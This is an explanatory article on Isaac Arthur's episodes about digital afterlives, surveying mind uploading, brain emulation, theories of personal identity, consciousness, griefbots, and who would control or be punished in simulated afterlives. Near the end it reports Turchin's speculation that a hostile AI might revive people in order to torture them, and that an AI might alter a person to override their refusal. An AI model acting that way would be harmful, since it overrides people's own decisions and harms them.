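# Isaac Arthur on digital afterlives and civilizations of uploaded minds

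## The episode, its author and the ideas it assumes

Mind uploading is a proposed technology for copying the information in a brain into a computer, which would then run it as a working mind. Nobody has done this to a person. If somebody did, a life might continue as a copy in a simulated world after the body died, and a society that kept enough copies running would have built something like the afterlives that religions describe. An artificial afterlife, in the broad sense, is any continued existence after death that people build, whether in a simulation or by other means.

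Isaac Arthur, an American science communicator, has discussed mind uploading and digital afterlives for a popular audience since at least 2017 in *Science & Futurism with Isaac Arthur* (SFIA), a video series and podcast about humanity's long-term future. Separate episodes cover copying minds, building afterlives, and the life and death of people who exist only as software.

### The episode

The closest match to the title "Digital Afterlife" is "Artificial Afterlives", a 32-minute episode, number 399, that Isaac Arthur released on 15 June 2023. No episode called "Digital Afterlife" appears among the titles in LanguaTalk's *Science & Futurism with Isaac Arthur* from April 2024 to April 2026, or in the show's feed of the same name from then until June 2026.

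In *Artificial Afterlives*, Arthur (2023) writes that people have contemplated a life after this one for as long as there has been history, and he wonders whether we might one day make such a life ourselves. He then asks, "And if so, will we create heavens or hells?" Engineers could in principle settle whether we can make an afterlife, but whether it would be a heaven or a hell depends on what its builders want and what they do to the people inside.

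His title is also broader than "Digital Afterlife", because an afterlife can be artificial without being digital. The digital kind is the relevant one for his episodes on uploading.

The episode is number 399, though Pod Engine's directory entry for the podcast, *Science & Futurism with Isaac Arthur*, listed 1,278 episodes on 8 October 2026. Most of the gap is double counting, because the podcast carries nearly every episode twice, once in full and once as "Narration Only". The rest comes from Arthur's numbering, which seems to follow the weekly Thursday release. Episode 500 came out on 22 May 2025, exactly 101 weeks after episode 399, and an extra released on a Sunday that month is numbered 498a.

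### Arthur and his method

Arthur created the series and writes, produces and narrates it himself. He is also president of the National Space Society, an American organisation that promotes space development. According to the biography in ivy.fm's *Podcast appearances and mentions of Isaac Arthur*, he graduated top of his class in physics at 20 and served in the US Army from 2003 to 2010, with a deployment to Iraq. The biography mentions no work in neuroscience or philosophy, the two fields that uploading depends on most.

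Arthur started the show in 2014 on a YouTube channel he had used to store home videos, according to an undated Luckbox magazine profile, *Science & Futurism with Isaac Arthur*. The show had a little over 200 episodes and 415,000 subscribers at the time of the profile. According to his biography, by March 2026 it had more than 800 episodes and over a million followers across several platforms. The biography also mentions that teachers use the episodes in classrooms and that he often consults for science-fiction authors and game studios.

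Each episode is a narrated essay on one topic. Most last between 27 and 36 minutes, according to the figures in Play Podcasts' *Science & Futurism with Isaac Arthur*, so "Artificial Afterlives" is of ordinary length. At a normal speaking pace, that is perhaps 5,000 words, which is short for a subject that includes brain science, personal identity and government. Guests are rare, which keeps the argument continuous but gives a neuroscientist who thinks a premise is wrong no chance to object. The tone is dry and jokey. In an October 2026 episode on white holes, for example, Arthur explains that a white hole is not "a black hole with positive vibes".

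Arthur usually assumes a technology, or a limit on technology, and then asks what people would do about it. In keeping with the show's description, "real science and careful speculation", he generally stays within known physics and focuses mostly on the social consequences. He introduces an episode on merging with alien civilizations by saying that first contact is easy but living together isn't. He goes slightly beyond known physics in an episode on magnetic monopoles, particles that some theories predict but nobody has found, when he imagines an ultra-dense material made of them.

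In this series, Arthur explores what would follow from a premise without predicting that it will come true. In one episode from the spring and early summer of 2026, he examines whether engineers can ever make fusion power practical. In another, a few weeks later, he supposes that they never do and lists what humanity would still have (solar power, fission, storage, beamed power). His episodes on digital minds work in the same way. His claims about what would follow if people could upload themselves can be right even if uploading proves impossible, so they can't be used to predict whether anyone will be uploaded in 2050.

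Arthur accordingly doesn't use these episodes to make dated forecasts or assign probabilities. His descriptions of them are full of "if" and "might", and they give no year or odds for the arrival of uploading. He does sometimes make forecasts, though. LanguaTalk has an episode from 29 December 2024 called "Predictions for Technology, Civilization & Our Future", and outside his own show he will put rough dates on subjects he knows well. On the podcast *The Space Show* in December 2025, he doubted Elon Musk's plan for a city on Mars by mid-century and thought that O'Neill cylinders, very large rotating space habitats, might not be built this century.

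### Arthur's episodes on digital minds

"Artificial Afterlives" came fairly late in a run of related episodes. By June 2023 Arthur had already dealt separately with how uploads might die, how uploading might work and what digital life might be like. The main ones, with their subjects as the published descriptions give them, are these:

- 26 October 2017, *Digital Death*: whether curing ageing or uploading minds would really make anyone immortal, judged against astronomical spans of time.
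- 7 June 2018, "Mind Uploading", 30 minutes: how uploading works, what else it could be good for, and what it implies for consciousness, identity and individuality, as TheTVDB's *Mind Uploading* (2018) summarises it.
- 7 May 2020, *Life as a Digital Being*: what such an existence would be like, and whether digital beings would deal with our world or live entirely in virtual ones.
- 15 June 2023, "Artificial Afterlives", 32 minutes: whether people might build afterlives, and of what kind.
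- 11 May 2025, *Post-Biological Civilizations*, 34 minutes: an extra episode, number 498a, with the subtitle "Life Beyond Flesh and Bone".
- 26 April 2026, *Post-Consciousness Civilizations*, extended edition: machine societies, and a future in which minds may no longer need awareness.

Arthur discusses fiction as well as science in these episodes. In the 2018 episode, he also discusses *The Singularity Trap*, a novel by Dennis E. Taylor that was his book of the month. Other episodes approach the subject through biology, such as one from March 2026 on brain implants and memory upgrades, in which Arthur asks how a culture of implants would affect identity.

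### The vocabulary

The distinction between "whole brain emulation" and "mind uploading" is worth keeping because several later arguments depend on it. People use the terms loosely, though. The podcast Philosophy For Our Times, for example, treats them as the technical and science-fiction names for the same thing.

*Mind uploading* means copying the information in a brain into a computer that then runs it as a working mind. Suppose a hospital scans the brain of a dying cellist, and a computer running the scan begins to talk about her last concert. If the computer is running a working mind, the hospital has uploaded her. The definition applies whether the scan destroys her brain or she recovers and meets her copy.

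The usual proposed route to that result is *whole brain emulation*, a computer model of a brain detailed enough to respond to sights and sounds as that brain would. Philosophy For Our Times describes a future ability to scan a human brain so finely that the replica could function, and perhaps even have experiences, as the original does. It puts the current record at a fruit fly. A model that reproduces the workings of a fly's brain is an emulation even though it contains no person.

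An *upload*, as a noun, is a person who exists as a running copy of a human mind. The cellist reminiscing in the computer is an upload, but a scan of her stored on a disk is not one until it runs.

*Digital person* is a broader term for anyone who runs on a computer, whether they began as a human being or originated there. If two uploads designed a child who never had a body, that child would be a digital person but not an upload. The same would be true of us if we were living in a simulation, the subject of Arthur's August 2026 episode, "Are We Living in a Simulation?" Arthur uses the phrase "digital being", and his description of the 2020 episode mentions both humans and artificial intelligence.

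The writer Holden Karnofsky has done much to spread the term "digital people". His *Digital People FAQ*, on the blog Cold Takes, includes a table comparing them with ordinary humans. Digital people would be easy to duplicate, they could run faster than a biological brain, and somebody could alter their experiences in any way at all. In the longer essay that the FAQ accompanies, *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, Karnofsky expects similar consequences from any technology, whether or not it relied on computers, that let people duplicate human minds and gave them extreme control over their experience and surroundings.

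A *griefbot* is a chatbot that imitates a dead person after training on that person's messages, voice or writings. A widower might, for example, exchange messages with a program trained on his wife's old texts. A griefbot differs from an uploaded mind in that its developers need no brain scan, though newspapers often class it as a digital afterlife.

Uploading in the full sense rests on *substrate independence*, the claim that a mind depends on the pattern of its processing and not on the material that carries it out. The standard comparison is with chess. Two players can begin a game on a wooden board, continue it by post and finish it on a screen, and it remains the same game because its positions and rules are what define it. People who accept substrate independence think the same is true of minds. In *Would you upload yourself?*, a 2014 magazine article, Blackford writes that if our minds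 are essentially what happens when brains perform certain complex computations, then very powerful computers should be able to duplicate them.

Arthur knew that the "if" is open to dispute. On the page for "Artificial Afterlives", he directs viewers to a companion video about free will and orchestrated objective reduction, a theory that ties consciousness to quantum events inside brain cells. He released a full public episode on the same subject on 30 June 2024. If that theory were correct, an ordinary computer could run the right pattern and still lack something the brain has.

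*Subjective time* is time as a mind experiences it. For a biological brain it keeps roughly in step with the clock. A mind on a computer need not keep step, because the hardware can run it faster or slower, and the relation is a simple multiplication:

subjective time = speed × clock time

Here, a speed of 1 means the speed of an ordinary brain. A mind running at a speed of 1,000 experiences a thousand days, or about two years and nine months, in one calendar day. For a mind running at one fiftieth, 50 years feel like one.

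Karnofsky's table includes a case in which a digital person makes temporary copies of themselves that run fast to do some work and then retire at slow speed. A copy that runs at 100 times normal speed for one week experiences 700 days, or close to two years. If it then retires at a hundredth of normal speed, the next two years of its life take two centuries of calendar time.

A figure for how long an upload might live could therefore mean years of experience or years of calendar time. At 1,000 times normal speed, a million years of experience would need computers that last a thousand years. At normal speed, it would need computers, and someone or something to repair them, for a million years, which is more than a hundred times as long as people have had writing.

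## Copying a mind, and whether the copy is the same person

In his description of the 2018 episode "Mind Uploading", Arthur promises many further uses for the technology without naming any, and he doesn't say whether he thinks a copy is the same person. For the mechanism, he links to *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap*, a 2008 report by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom on what emulating a brain would involve. He had already addressed the philosophical side in "Consciousness and Identity", which his website lists as the fifth part of a series called Existential Crisis.

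### From a brain to a running model

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reassessed the field 17 years after the roadmap. It distinguishes a simulation, which produces the same outputs as a brain, from an emulation, which produces them for the same internal reasons. Its example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, the model would probably make one up, whereas an emulation would either have the memory or report that it didn't. A griefbot is a simulation in this sense, which is why uploading has to start from the brain.

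Today's methods for scanning a brain start with a dead one. Researchers fix it chemically, cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick and image them with electron microscopes. The images show the synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another, but reveal little about the chemistry there, such as which receptors are present. Because the process destroys the brain, a lab that later needed the receptor data might have no way to recover it. A newer method, expansion microscopy, swells the tissue until the synapses are visible under a light microscope, and it keeps more of the chemical labels.

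Software then traces each neuron from section to section, and people correct its mistakes. One error can join two cells that never touched, or cut a long fibre in half. Zanichelli and colleagues put the cost of a finished neuron at about $16,500 for the first map of a worm and roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. Even at $100 each, the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons cites a 2023 estimate of $7–21 billion just for people to proofread the 70 million neurons of a mouse, though better software has since cut that cost sharply. The largest piece of human brain imaged in this detail is about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole, and people have fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

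The finished map would be surprisingly small. As an illustration, take 10^14 connections, since the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* gives more than 100 trillion for a human brain, and allow each one a 4-byte number for its strength:

10^14 connections × 4 bytes = 4 × 10^14 bytes = 400 terabytes

Twenty large hard drives would hold the 400-terabyte wiring map. But that map allows only 4 bytes per connection, too few even to identify one neuron among 86 billion. Adding 5 bytes per connection for an address would bring the total to 900 terabytes. The raw images would be millions of times larger than the 400-terabyte map, at between 1 and 2.8 zettabytes in the two published versions of the report. The web version, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, gives 1–3 petabytes of working memory and about 10^19 operations per second as the requirements for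 running a human-scale model.

A map of a brain's connections also omits much of what the connections do. The roundworm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons, and researchers published its wiring in 1986. Models now reproduce some of its behaviour, but nobody has emulated its brain. Davy Deng, a doctoral student working on the problem at MIT, told the McGovern Institute that the wiring alone doesn't hold enough information.

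The missing facts have to come from living animals. Researchers record neurons' activity and switch chosen neurons on or off to see what changes. The best recordings so far capture at once about 80% of a zebrafish larva's brain or half of the worm's neurons, usually too slowly to catch individual signals. Zanichelli and colleagues expect such recordings to remain extremely difficult in mammals for the foreseeable future. They propose to use small animals to learn how a neuron's structure predicts its behaviour, and then apply the rule to larger brains. An artificial afterlife would depend heavily on that plan, because a dead brain has no activity left to record.

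Running the model then requires deciding how much biology to include, and nobody knows how much is enough. The web version of the report sets a minimum: nearly all the neurons, accurate wiring, a variety of cell types, at least a simple model of each neuron, and timing fine enough for individual signals. That list leaves out plasticity, the changes in connections that let a brain learn. Without it, an upload might talk fluently about the past but never form another lasting memory. Computing power seems less of an obstacle. Labs have already run simplified networks approaching the size of a human brain on large clusters of graphics chips, though without a map of a human brain's wiring.

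Finally, the model needs a body and a world, real or virtual. Light, sound and hormones have to reach the right neurons, and the model's output has to become speech or movement. A good brain model would look broken if it were badly connected to its body, while a bad or irrelevant one can look very good.

### The fruit fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco startup, explained how it had made a virtual fruit fly that had become famous online. In a video, the fly follows taste cues towards slices of banana, stops to clean off virtual dust, then walks on and eats. Michael Andregg, the company's chief executive, wrote on X, "We've uploaded a fruit fly".

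Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a virtual fly made by joining existing models. The brain model has about 140,000 simplified neurons and 50 million connections, with wiring taken from a real fly. A second model covers part of the visual system. The body has 87 joints and obeys simulated physics. Every 15 milliseconds, events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons, the brain model responds, and a few of its outputs steer the body.

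Those few outputs are the weak point. A fly has over 1,000 neurons carrying commands down from its brain. Eon used a handful, and the team partly chose by hand how to link them to movement. They give instructions such as "forward", "turn" or "groom", and separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, then move the legs. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* points out that in a living fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord do that work. Eon modelled none of them. The model also largely omits learning, hormones and states such as hunger. Eon admits that the visual activity, which looks impressive in the video, hardly affects what the fly does. A short script telling the fly to groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar and otherwise walk could have produced much the same video.

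Bing Wen Brunton and her team at the University of Washington made the point by getting a virtual fly body to walk with a *worm's* wiring, using an artificial network trained to translate between the two. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, agrees that the company's fly is not a full copy. Shiu also co-wrote the *State of Brain Emulation* report and holds equity in Eon, so his concession carries some weight.

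Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, have since announced a complete wiring map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, including the part that Eon's model lacked. Enthusiasts soon had virtual flies playing video games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined how the demonstrations worked and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". The virtual fly that played Beat Saber had trained heavily on one song and couldn't play others.

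As with the fly, a family who talked to a human upload and recognised every joke would learn something about its outputs but very little about whether the emulation was faithful. Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation, argues that a proper test has to compare activity inside the model with known activity in the biological brain. For a human brain, that test would involve over 600,000 times as many neurons as for the fly. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts human emulation "a few decades away". In 2025, fewer than 500 people worldwide were working directly on the problem.

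### One patient, two people

Suppose all of this works, and a hospital scans the cellist from the earlier example on Sunday night without harming her, which no known method could do at this level of detail. On Monday two people remember her last concert, one in a bed and one in a computer. Did the woman who went in on Sunday escape her illness, as she had hoped?

Many people would say no, because the woman in the bed is the cellist, she is still ill, and the upload is somebody else with her memories. In the Lifeboat Foundation's *Why Uploading Creates Only a Clone*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy defends this view, arguing that personal survival requires continuity, which duplication doesn't provide. If her doctors offered to stop treatment because she was already safe in the computer, she would object, and most of us would take her side. It is also hard to see how killing her could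 turn the upload into her, since her death would change nothing about the upload. On this view, a destructive scan would kill the original person and create someone with a false belief about their past.

A rival tradition going back to John Locke holds that you survive as whoever carries on your psychology. Eric Olson, a philosopher who rejects this theory, explains that it implies an upload would be you, because the upload's mental life would resemble yours and result from it in much the same way that your mental life today results from yesterday's.

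The woman in the bed also passes this test. If she and the upload are both the cellist, they must be the same person, but they can't be, since one has a fever and the other doesn't. The usual response is to add a rule against branching, so that psychological continuity preserves you only if a single person continues you. Under that rule, the upload is the cellist if the scan kills the woman in the bed, but someone else if a nurse revives her in the next room. The philosopher Derek Parfit kept the rule and concluded that what matters in survival is psychological connection, not identity. The Sunday cellist has that connection with both the woman and the upload.

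Keith Wiley, who sits on the board of Carboncopies, drops the rule in *Nondestructive Mind Uploading and the Stream of Consciousness* (2023). He thinks one person has become two, much as a cell divides, and that neither has the better claim to be the original. He avoids the contradiction by treating personal identity as a one-way relation, from a later person back to an earlier one. Each of the two can truly say "I was the cellist", but it doesn't follow that they are the same person as each other. He thinks her question on Sunday about which of them she will become has no answer because it is badly formed.

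Wiley mainly argues against the intuition that she would obviously stay in the bed. A common argument for it is that *you* would still be looking out through your old eyes, but this already assumes that "you" means the person in the bed. He also argues that survival doesn't require an unbroken stream of consciousness. Neurons stop working below about 21°C, yet doctors have revived patients whose bodies had cooled to under 14°C. Wiley says one of them went an hour without any neurons firing, and nobody thinks a different person woke up.

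The cold patients show that a person can survive a complete gap in brain activity, but not that a copy is enough, because each patient woke up with the brain she already had. Someone who believes a person *is* her brain or body can accept all of this, and Wiley leaves those theories to other writings. His view may also comfort the dying less than it first appears to. If the woman in the bed dies on Friday and the upload remembers nothing of her last week, nobody continues the person who lived through that week. Branching makes a good case for a scan at the moment of death, but a weaker one for a backup made ten years earlier.

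### Whether anyone is there

All three views assume that an uploaded mind would be conscious. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, doubts this. In his book *Being You* (2021) and the later paper *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, he links consciousness to being alive. He argues that brains constantly predict the signals from their senses. Their most basic predictions concern the state of the body, such as its heartbeat and blood chemistry, because an animal that can't regulate these dies. On Seth's account, emotions and the basic feeling of being alive are how this regulation feels from the inside.

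The regulation continues down into the cells, which have to keep themselves alive while they signal. A brain therefore has no clean division between what it does and what it is made of, unlike a computer, which engineers designed so that the same program could run on different machines. If experience depends on the living process, an emulation could reproduce every signal and still feel nothing, just as a simulated storm makes nothing wet. Seth considers this view plausible but doesn't claim to have proved it.

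Functionalists, who hold that a mental state is whatever plays the right role in a mind's workings, reply with a slower method of uploading. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, mentions gradual replacement of the brain as an alternative to scanning it. A surgeon could replace one of the cellist's neurons with a chip that responds to every signal exactly as the neuron did, then replace another, and continue until no neurons remain. Her behaviour would never change, because every chip would do its neuron's job, and she would still say that the music sounds as rich as ever.

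If silicon can't support experience, hers must have disappeared somewhere along the way. It might have stopped all at once, but then replacing a single neuron would have ended it. Or it might have faded while she sincerely reported that it hadn't, which would make her badly wrong about her own experience even though she was reasoning well. David Chalmers, who developed the argument in the 1990s, finds both possibilities hard to believe and concludes that her experience would most likely survive. He is not a materialist. According to the blog post *Mind uploading and continuity*, he thinks consciousness is non-physical but accompanies the right functions.

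The argument assumes that a chip could do everything a neuron does. Seth can answer that only a living cell can do that, in which case the surgeon could never make even the first replacement. If such chips are possible, Chalmers has a strong case, but only for exact functional copies. His argument doesn't support an upload built like Eon's fly, with no hormones and no learning. Measurement won't settle the question soon either. Caitlin Lienkaemper, a neuroscientist at MIT, told the McGovern Institute that no theory of consciousness is yet good enough for us to trust a measurement based on it, and that a theory that worked for brains might not work for machines.

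### What Arthur's scenario needs

Arthur asks whether we will create heavens or hells. We could create digital ones only if two of these claims are true. Emulation has to work for a whole person, including the ability to learn, and the emulation has to be conscious. If Seth is right, the emulation would not be conscious and nobody would experience a digital afterlife, although people might still build another kind of artificial afterlife by preserving or regrowing living brains.

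Whether "afterlife" is the right word depends on whether the copy is the same person. The cellist herself lives on only if the psychological view or the branching view is right, though if she agrees with Parfit, a close enough successor is as good. If Yampolskiy is right, she is dead, and the inhabitants of her heaven are new people who wrongly remember having lived before. They could still be happy or miserable. Arthur's societies of digital beings depend even less on the answer, since a person who began life in a computer isn't a copy of anyone.

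## Who would enter an artificial afterlife, and who would run it

In his published description of "Artificial Afterlives", Arthur doesn't answer his question about heavens and hells. He doesn't judge whether any religion is right, and he doesn't mention computers or any other way to build an afterlife.

Arthur (2025), in *After the Singularity*, lists "Digital Heaven" as the second of four scenarios for life after machine intelligence outgrows human understanding, between "The AI Utopia" and "The AI Wasteland". The segment lasts 86 seconds, or about 200 words at a normal speaking pace, which is hardly enough to work out who would get in or who could switch the afterlife off. If a superintelligence already exists by then, it might run the afterlife itself, and the people inside might have no company or government to complain to.

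Other writers have examined admission and control in more detail.

### Admission and coercion

In a 2016 Atlantic article, excerpted on an academic blog as *Neuroscientist Explores the Ethical Quandries of a Digital Afterlife*, the Princeton neuroscientist Michael Graziano argues that a digital afterlife would probably be "a gated community". Simulating millions or billions of brains would take enormous resources, so somebody would have to choose who got in. They might choose the rich, the well connected or one ethnic group, or reward a Nobel laureate or a suicide bomber with a place. Graziano allows that computing could become so plentiful that everyone gets in free, but he thinks this less likely.

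Current hardware figures support him. A leading AI chip performs around 10^15 operations per second, so an upload that needed 10^19 would require about 10,000 chips. About 60 million people die each year, so admitting all of them would take 600 billion chips, and another 600 billion the next year because the earlier arrivals would still be using theirs.

But the shortage might not last. If the computing power that a given sum buys doubled every two years, it would grow a millionfold in 40 years, and running everyone who died in a year would then cost as much as 600,000 chips do today. An operator could also save money by running people slowly. At a hundredth of normal speed, the chips for one person could serve a hundred in turn, though each would experience less than four days per year. An afterlife could therefore admit everyone and still be very unequal, with the rich experiencing a hundred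 times as much life as the poor.

The Russian transhumanist Alexey Turchin expects admission to spread through families. In *You only live twice* (2019), he argues that if we revive even one person, she may want her parents back, they will want theirs, and eventually we will have to revive almost everybody. This gives the people inside a good reason to want open admission, but it doesn't give them any power over whoever owns the computers.

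Graziano also worries about that power. Religions can already influence people by promising an afterlife that nobody can check, and he thinks a demagogue who could offer a real, verifiable one would be far more coercive. But a follower could verify very little by talking to her dead comrades, since a good imitation would sound the same. A demagogue might therefore get most of the power Graziano fears from a convincing fake.

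Whoever ran a real afterlife would also have power over the people in it. Karnofsky warns on Cold Takes that digital people could face "scary levels of control" if the law doesn't protect their rights. A government could promise a soldier a place in heaven while threatening her father, who already lives there. It could also break its promise after she had died for it, when she could no longer desert. Graziano calls the prospect an ethical nightmare but says he remains optimistic. He returned to the idea of a virtual afterlife three years later in *What happens if your mind lives for ever on the internet?* (2019).

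### Griefbots and the two kinds of digital immortality

Companies already sell imitations of the dead. *AI Can Create 'Ghosts' Of Lost Loved Ones* (Mundell, 2026) names HereAfterAI, Project December and Séance AI among the services that turn a dead person's photos and messages into a digital "ghost". According to *The Datafication of the Soul*, a 2026 journal editorial by Nairn and Bhargava, scholars call this "weak" digital immortality, as opposed to the "strong" kind, which is mind uploading.

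Only the strong kind raises Graziano's problem of admission. If a company refuses to make a griefbot of the cellist, it may deprive her widower of some comfort, but it doesn't exclude the cellist herself from anything.

In *Designing Conversations with the Dead*, Manning, Sullivan and colleagues (2026) had 16 people try two chatbot designs, one that spoke about a dead person in the third person and one that spoke as that person. Each volunteer had lost someone and first supplied a short description of that person's character and way of talking, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Would You Chat With an AI Ghost of a Deceased Loved One?* A researcher reviewed the bot's replies before passing them on. The magazine reports that some bereaved people may find such conversations comforting. But a volunteer who found the bot familiar was partly recognising their own description, so the familiarity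 is poor evidence that anything of the dead person had survived.

Users seem to know this. In *Remember You*, Li and Lan (2026) interviewed 26 of them and found that they actively construct the dead person's digital representation. Anthony, who uses a bot based on a dead cousin, describes it in *AI Chatbots Let People Keep Dead Loved Ones Alive* as "just talking to a character". In *Should death do us part?*, Nairn and Bhargava found a similar attitude among people who had only watched a documentary about the technology. Most of the 1,012 YouTube comments they analysed treated digital immortality as a simulation rather than as the person carrying on.

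In *Digital survival with griefbots*, the philosopher Nathaniel Gan (2026) proposes a "conativist" theory, on which a griefbot might still let a person survive to a degree. Roughly, theories of this type make survival depend on what a person cares about. A comedian who cared above all that people kept hearing her jokes might then survive a little in a bot that told them. Even if Gan is right, that doesn't put her in heaven or hell, because a bot that only tells her jokes can't be happy or miserable on her behalf.

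Some philosophers also reject the strong kind. Nairn and Bhargava cite Joseph Ulatowski, who argues that a digital entity could never truly understand an embodied, mortal life because it never had a body. The objection seems stronger against a griefbot than against an upload, whose memories of having a body would come from a brain that had one.

Griefbots give an early look at who might run an afterlife. Mourners can suffer a "second loss" when a company deletes a dead person's data, puts it behind a paywall or lets the software become obsolete. *The Datafication of the Soul* takes the term from the researcher Debra Bassett. The editorial also discusses *Upload*, a television series in which life after death depends on subscriptions and on who owns the account. If a subscription lapses, a griefbot's user loses the dead person again, but an upload could herself die, or at least be suspended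 for a long time. An upload also couldn't move to a competitor unless her current provider agreed to transfer her.

### Rebuilding the dead from their records

Uploading cannot help people who died without a usable brain scan. The roboticist Hans Moravec hoped that a powerful enough computer could recover them from whatever information survived. According to The New Atlantis, such a computer might recover Isaac Newton from a copy of his *Principia* and any faint disturbances his spoken words had left in the air.

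In *Digital Immortality*, Turchin (2018) gives instructions for acting on a similar hope. He advises people to record and describe themselves now so that a superintelligent AI can one day rebuild them. He ranks this as plan C, behind extending life and freezing the body.

Turchin compares the task to finding the rule behind a string of numbers. Given 1, 4, 9, 16, 25, most of us would say that the rule is n² and that the next number is 36. But another rule fits the same five numbers:

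n² + (n−1)(n−2)(n−3)(n−4)(n−5)

The long product is zero for each of the first five numbers and 120 for the sixth, so this rule gives 156 instead of 36. We prefer n² because it is simpler, and a longer string would soon show whether it is right.

A brain is much harder, because its "rule" is far longer than its output. Turchin allows about 10^16 bytes to describe a brain's connections. He estimates that speech and movement produce about 1 kilobyte per second, or 2 terabytes in 70 years, which is 5,000 times less. A huge number of different brains could have produced the same lifetime of behaviour, and they might react differently to something new. For example, Turchin says he doesn't know how he would react to winning a million dollars.

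He replies that nobody needs the original brain back. People constantly lose neurons and forget things without becoming someone else, so a copy should count as the same person if it differs from the original by no more than ordinary forgetting would cause. His strict standard allows only as much change as one night's sleep makes, which he puts at about 0.1%, while his mild standard allows the loss of the past year's memories. He thinks only the mild one is realistic, partly because dying people rarely record their last days.

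Turchin puts conscious memory at about 1 gigabyte, and he thinks 10 megabytes might hold most of what is distinctive and important about a person. That is about five times the length of *War and Peace*, or 10,000 pages, which someone could dictate in about 100 days. The best facts to record are those that rule out the most other possible minds. A preference for eggs at breakfast predicts what someone will eat on many mornings, but millions of people share it, so Turchin would rather have the person's drawings.

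The comparison with forgetting is flawed because someone who forgets a year is left with a gap, while a reconstruction's gaps would be filled with guesses. If the records fit equally well with a woman who secretly loved her sister's husband and one who didn't, a superintelligence could find every clue in the archive and still have to pick one of them. Turchin can't dismiss the secret as unimportant, because his own standard covers private thoughts, dreams and hidden emotions. His method looks better for people who recorded more of these, such as a devoted diarist, than for Newton.

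Turchin also estimates the odds. He lists six conditions, among them that personal identity survives copying and that a benevolent superintelligence appears and chooses to revive people. Knowing little about any of them, he gives each a probability of one half:

(1/2)^6 = 1/64 ≈ 1.6%

He settles on about 1% as a reasonable estimate, though he suspects the chances are higher. The result depends almost entirely on giving each condition a probability of one half. With 0.8 for each, it is 26%, and with 0.3 it is 0.07%. Turchin notes that the data must also survive until the AI arrives, which lowers the figure further.

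Turchin has a more extravagant plan for people who left no records. In *You only live twice*, he imagines an AI that simulates all of human history, starting perhaps 5,000 years ago, and saves each person's mind at the moment of death. It would then place them in an afterlife like the one they expected from their religion and gradually tell them the truth. He admits that our uncertainty about the past is the main technical problem. His solution is to vary the circumstances of people's lives at random, so that every possible person is revived in some branch of a quantum multiverse. If this worked, it would revive any given medieval farmer along with countless farmers who never lived, and nobody could tell which ones had lived.

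An afterlife that admits everybody would include people who don't want to be in it. Nairn and Bhargava mention a proposed "do not bot me" clause, which would let people refuse digital imitation in advance. Turchin is less willing to accept a refusal. He suggests that an AI could remove the causes of a suicide, such as pain or unrequited love, or else continue only the part of the person that wanted to live, which looks very much like changing the person to override their decision.

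Turchin takes more seriously the fear that a hostile AI might revive people to torture them. He argues that friendly AIs would respect a written refusal and hostile ones wouldn't, so refusing only makes it more likely that any copy of you is controlled by a hostile AI. That is a fair point about written refusals, but it doesn't apply to someone who burns her diaries, because a hostile AI needs the records too. Turchin also hopes that friendly AIs will be more common and will make so many happy copies of each mind that any given copy is probably safe, but this wouldn't help the copies being tortured.

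### Punishment when time can run faster

A digital hell could begin without a hostile AI if an ordinary court sentenced an upload to ten years and didn't specify whether it meant years as the upload experienced them or years in the outside world. An upload running faster than real time could experience far more than ten years.

| Speed of the prisoner's mind | Calendar time needed for ten years of experience | Experience during ten calendar years |
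|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000 of normal | 10,000 years | 3.65 days |
| Normal | 10 years | 10 years |
| 1,000 times normal | 3.65 days | 10,000 years |

A human prisoner who is locked up for ten years also experiences ten years, but an uploaded prisoner can be run faster or slower, so the two lengths can differ. If the court mainly wants to make her suffer or give her time to reform, it will count the years she experiences, and running her fast could let her finish her sentence within a week. If it wants to protect the public, it will count calendar years. It could then run her so slowly that she experienced less than four days while her friends aged a decade.

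If a prisoner's mind runs at 1,000 times normal speed, she waits what feels like nearly 17 hours when a visitor takes one minute to answer a question. She is in solitary confinement unless the operator also speeds up companions for her.

A court that limited a sentence only in calendar time would hardly limit it at all. If hardware ever allowed a mind to run at a million times normal speed, a prisoner would experience about 5,500 years in a weekend. Any hell that people built would end eventually, since no computer lasts forever, but that wouldn't help anyone who had millions of years still to serve. A workable law would need to state the sentence in subjective time and separately limit how long the prisoner stayed away from everyone else.

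The cost of computing gives a little protection against long punishments. A year of experience takes the same total amount of computing at any speed, so punishing someone for 1,000 years would use computing that could have given somebody else 1,000 years in heaven. A government short of chips might hesitate to do this, but cheap computing would make long punishments affordable as well as let more people into heaven.

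Even with the clock settled, it isn't obvious how long a fair sentence would be. Ten years is an eighth of an 80-year life but only a thousandth of a 10,000-year one, so a prosecutor might argue that long-lived people should serve longer. That seems wrong if punishment should match the harm done, because a year of misery hurts no less when many better years follow it. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, warn that we can't always simply apply current human norms to digital minds, and prison sentences are a clear example. Turchin's reconstructions would be even harder to judge, because one of them might sincerely confess to a murder that the AI had invented to fill a gap in the archive.

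### Whether somebody has already built one

Arthur has also raised the possibility that we live in an ancestor simulation, a re-creation of earlier people detailed enough for them to have minds. The description of his episode *What Are Ancestor Simulations... And Are We Living In One* suggests that people may one day simulate our world and our minds, "and perhaps we already did in the past". If we live in such a simulation, its builders could have prepared an afterlife for us without our knowing.

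Nick Bostrom's simulation argument, which he explains on the Lex Fridman Podcast, is the usual basis for taking seriously the idea that we live in a simulation. He argues that at least one of three things is true: almost all civilisations at our stage die out before they can build such simulations, almost all that could build them choose not to, or we are almost certainly living in one. The argument doesn't establish which of the three is true.

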